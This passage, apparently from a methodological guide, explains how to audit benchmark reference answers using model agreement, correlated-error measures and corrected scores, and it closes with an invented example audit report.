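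Models trained before the errors appeared are a useful comparison. If only newer models repeat an error, they probably learned it from recent pages. If an older model gave the same false answer, it can't have learned it from a later page. The page's writer may have taken the error from a model, or the writer and the model may both have made a natural mistake. Twelve questions are too few to measure the effect precisely, but they are enough to show which answers to investigate.

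### When agreement between models is good evidence

One shortcut is to ask several models and accept the answer that most of them give. This works well for catching invented references. Naser collected 69,557 citations and checked them against three scholarly databases. Titles that only one model gave matched a real publication 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more.

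The reason is that invented titles vary, so two models rarely invent the same one, whereas both may have seen a real title many times. Even repeating a request to one model helped distinguish real citations from invented ones. Citations that appeared in only one of three attempts matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two.

The improvement is probably smaller than the reported figures. Naser counted a citation as real only if its details closely matched a database entry. GPT-4.1-mini with web search checked 75 citations just below the cutoff and found 71 to be genuine. Many of the citations counted as invented were therefore real papers with garbled details, and two models are unlikely to garble a title in the same way. Some prompts also gave the models a list of candidate papers. If the consensus figures include those prompts, part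 of the agreement came from the list. The ten models were also small or mid-sized, and the test covered only whether a paper existed, not whether it supported a claim.

Agreement also works well on difficult mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used it to choose among 12 answers that one model had given to each problem from a 2024 competition. The model's most frequent answer was right for 36.7% of the problems, while the answer favoured by a panel of different models was right for 56.7%, the highest score possible with those candidates. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so the models' wrong answers were spread out.

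### When models share the mistake

Models that learned a false date from the same pages tend to give the same wrong answer. Suppose three models have all learned the same false answer to 5% of the questions. On the other 95%, each model knows the answer to 80% and makes independent mistakes on the rest. All three give the true answer to about 49% of all questions (0.95 × 0.8³) and the same learned false answer to 5%, so about 9% of their unanimous answers are false.

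Requiring ten similar models to agree makes this worse, because it removes many true answers on which one model made a mistake but keeps the errors that all ten share. All ten give the true answer to only about 10% of the questions, but they still give the same false answer to 5%, so a third of the unanimous answers are now false.

Liu defines the shared-error floor as the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. It equals the probability that all the models are wrong, multiplied by *s*ᴹ, where *s* is the chance that a wrong model gives the common false answer and *M* is the number of models. The measured floor was zero on the two sets of competition problems, 3% on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure partly to the limited number of answer options. Some of those shared errors may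 also come from wrong reference answers, because Liu counted any answer that differed from the reference as a mistake.

Other studies have found that models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies developed them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on one leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasts are unusual in that a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once, but this applies to people too.

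*HalluScore* (2026) looked at whether models invented facts on the same questions. The overlap was 61.6% between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. Two models can fail on the same question with different answers, so the overlap doesn't measure how often they would confirm each other's errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, turned the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

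equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Five small models, each given two different prompts, served as ten judges of which of two responses was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate than the small models, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth only 1.4 independent judges and made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

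Voting can still be useful. A majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, better than a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models. But a vote can do worse than its best member. On the Colombian law questions, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

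Models sometimes give the same wrong answer because a question makes that answer especially attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* corrects for this across 38 models. For each pair, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question normally coincide, and counts only agreement beyond that level. Pairs still shared more errors than expected, especially if their free-form writing had similar patterns.

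That correction is useful for choosing two judges that complement each other, but an auditor shouldn't use it to look for circular reporting. If nearly every model has learned 1928 from the tourism site and its copies, the correction treats 1928 as an attractive wrong answer and subtracts it, which removes the most widespread error from the results.

### What to publish

The error rate and its interval come first, together with the number of answers that the auditor couldn't trace. Corrected scores take a little more work. For each model, the auditor finds the sampled questions with wrong references and counts the true answers that lost credit and the false answers that gained it:

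corrected score = reported score + (true answers marked wrong − false answers marked right) / sample size

In the earlier example with 3% of references wrong, model A scored 57.1% and model B 56.5%. Suppose that on the nine wrong references in a sample of 300, A repeated seven and gave the true answer once, while B repeated one and gave the true answer six times. Correcting the references lowers A's score by 2 points to 55.1% and raises B's to 58.2%.

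The order has reversed, but the evidence comes from only nine questions. A 95% interval for B's corrected lead runs from roughly zero to more than six points. To determine which model scores higher, the auditor can check every question on which the two models gave different answers. Where they gave the same answer, a correction changes both scores equally and doesn't affect the gap. This targeted check can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, so it has to be kept separate from the random sample.

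The auditor should regrade saved answers against the corrected references, using the same grader. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, settings and grading of their eight benchmarks, nine of ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark, although the questions and reference answers stayed the same. One model lost 85.9 points because its output stopped at the first line break. New runs with different settings could therefore change scores for reasons unrelated to the references.

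If a panel of models helped with the grading, the statistical test has to count each question once, however many judges voted on it. Ten judges' votes on 100 questions are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant when every vote was counted separately but not when each question was counted once.

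Grouping models into tiers is often more honest than ranking them individually. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* compared every pair of models on the questions where one was right and the other wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly ahead on the multiple-choice questions, but Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 were too close to separate, so the paper puts them in a single tier.

If the builder also removes questions, it helps to publish a score after each change. Haas and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, using a score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as they resolved conflicts between sources and added acceptable ranges for numbers, then fell to 55.6% when they removed easy questions. A reader who saw only the first and last figures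 would think the corrections had made little difference.

A short report on the invented audit could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample | 340 questions drawn at random; 300 answers traced to a primary source, 40 not traced |
| Error rate | 3.0% of traced answers; 95% interval 1.6–5.6% |
| Origin of the errors | Six appeared on several pages that shared other errors; three were misreadings by the builder |
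| Wrong references repeated | Model A seven of nine; model B one of nine |
| Known false answers | Model A gave 30 of 100, and 12 of 100 on control questions |
| Scores, reported and corrected | Model A 57.1% and 55.1%; model B 56.5% and 58.2% |
| Rankings | Model A's lead does not survive; model B's lead needs a check of every question on which the two differ |
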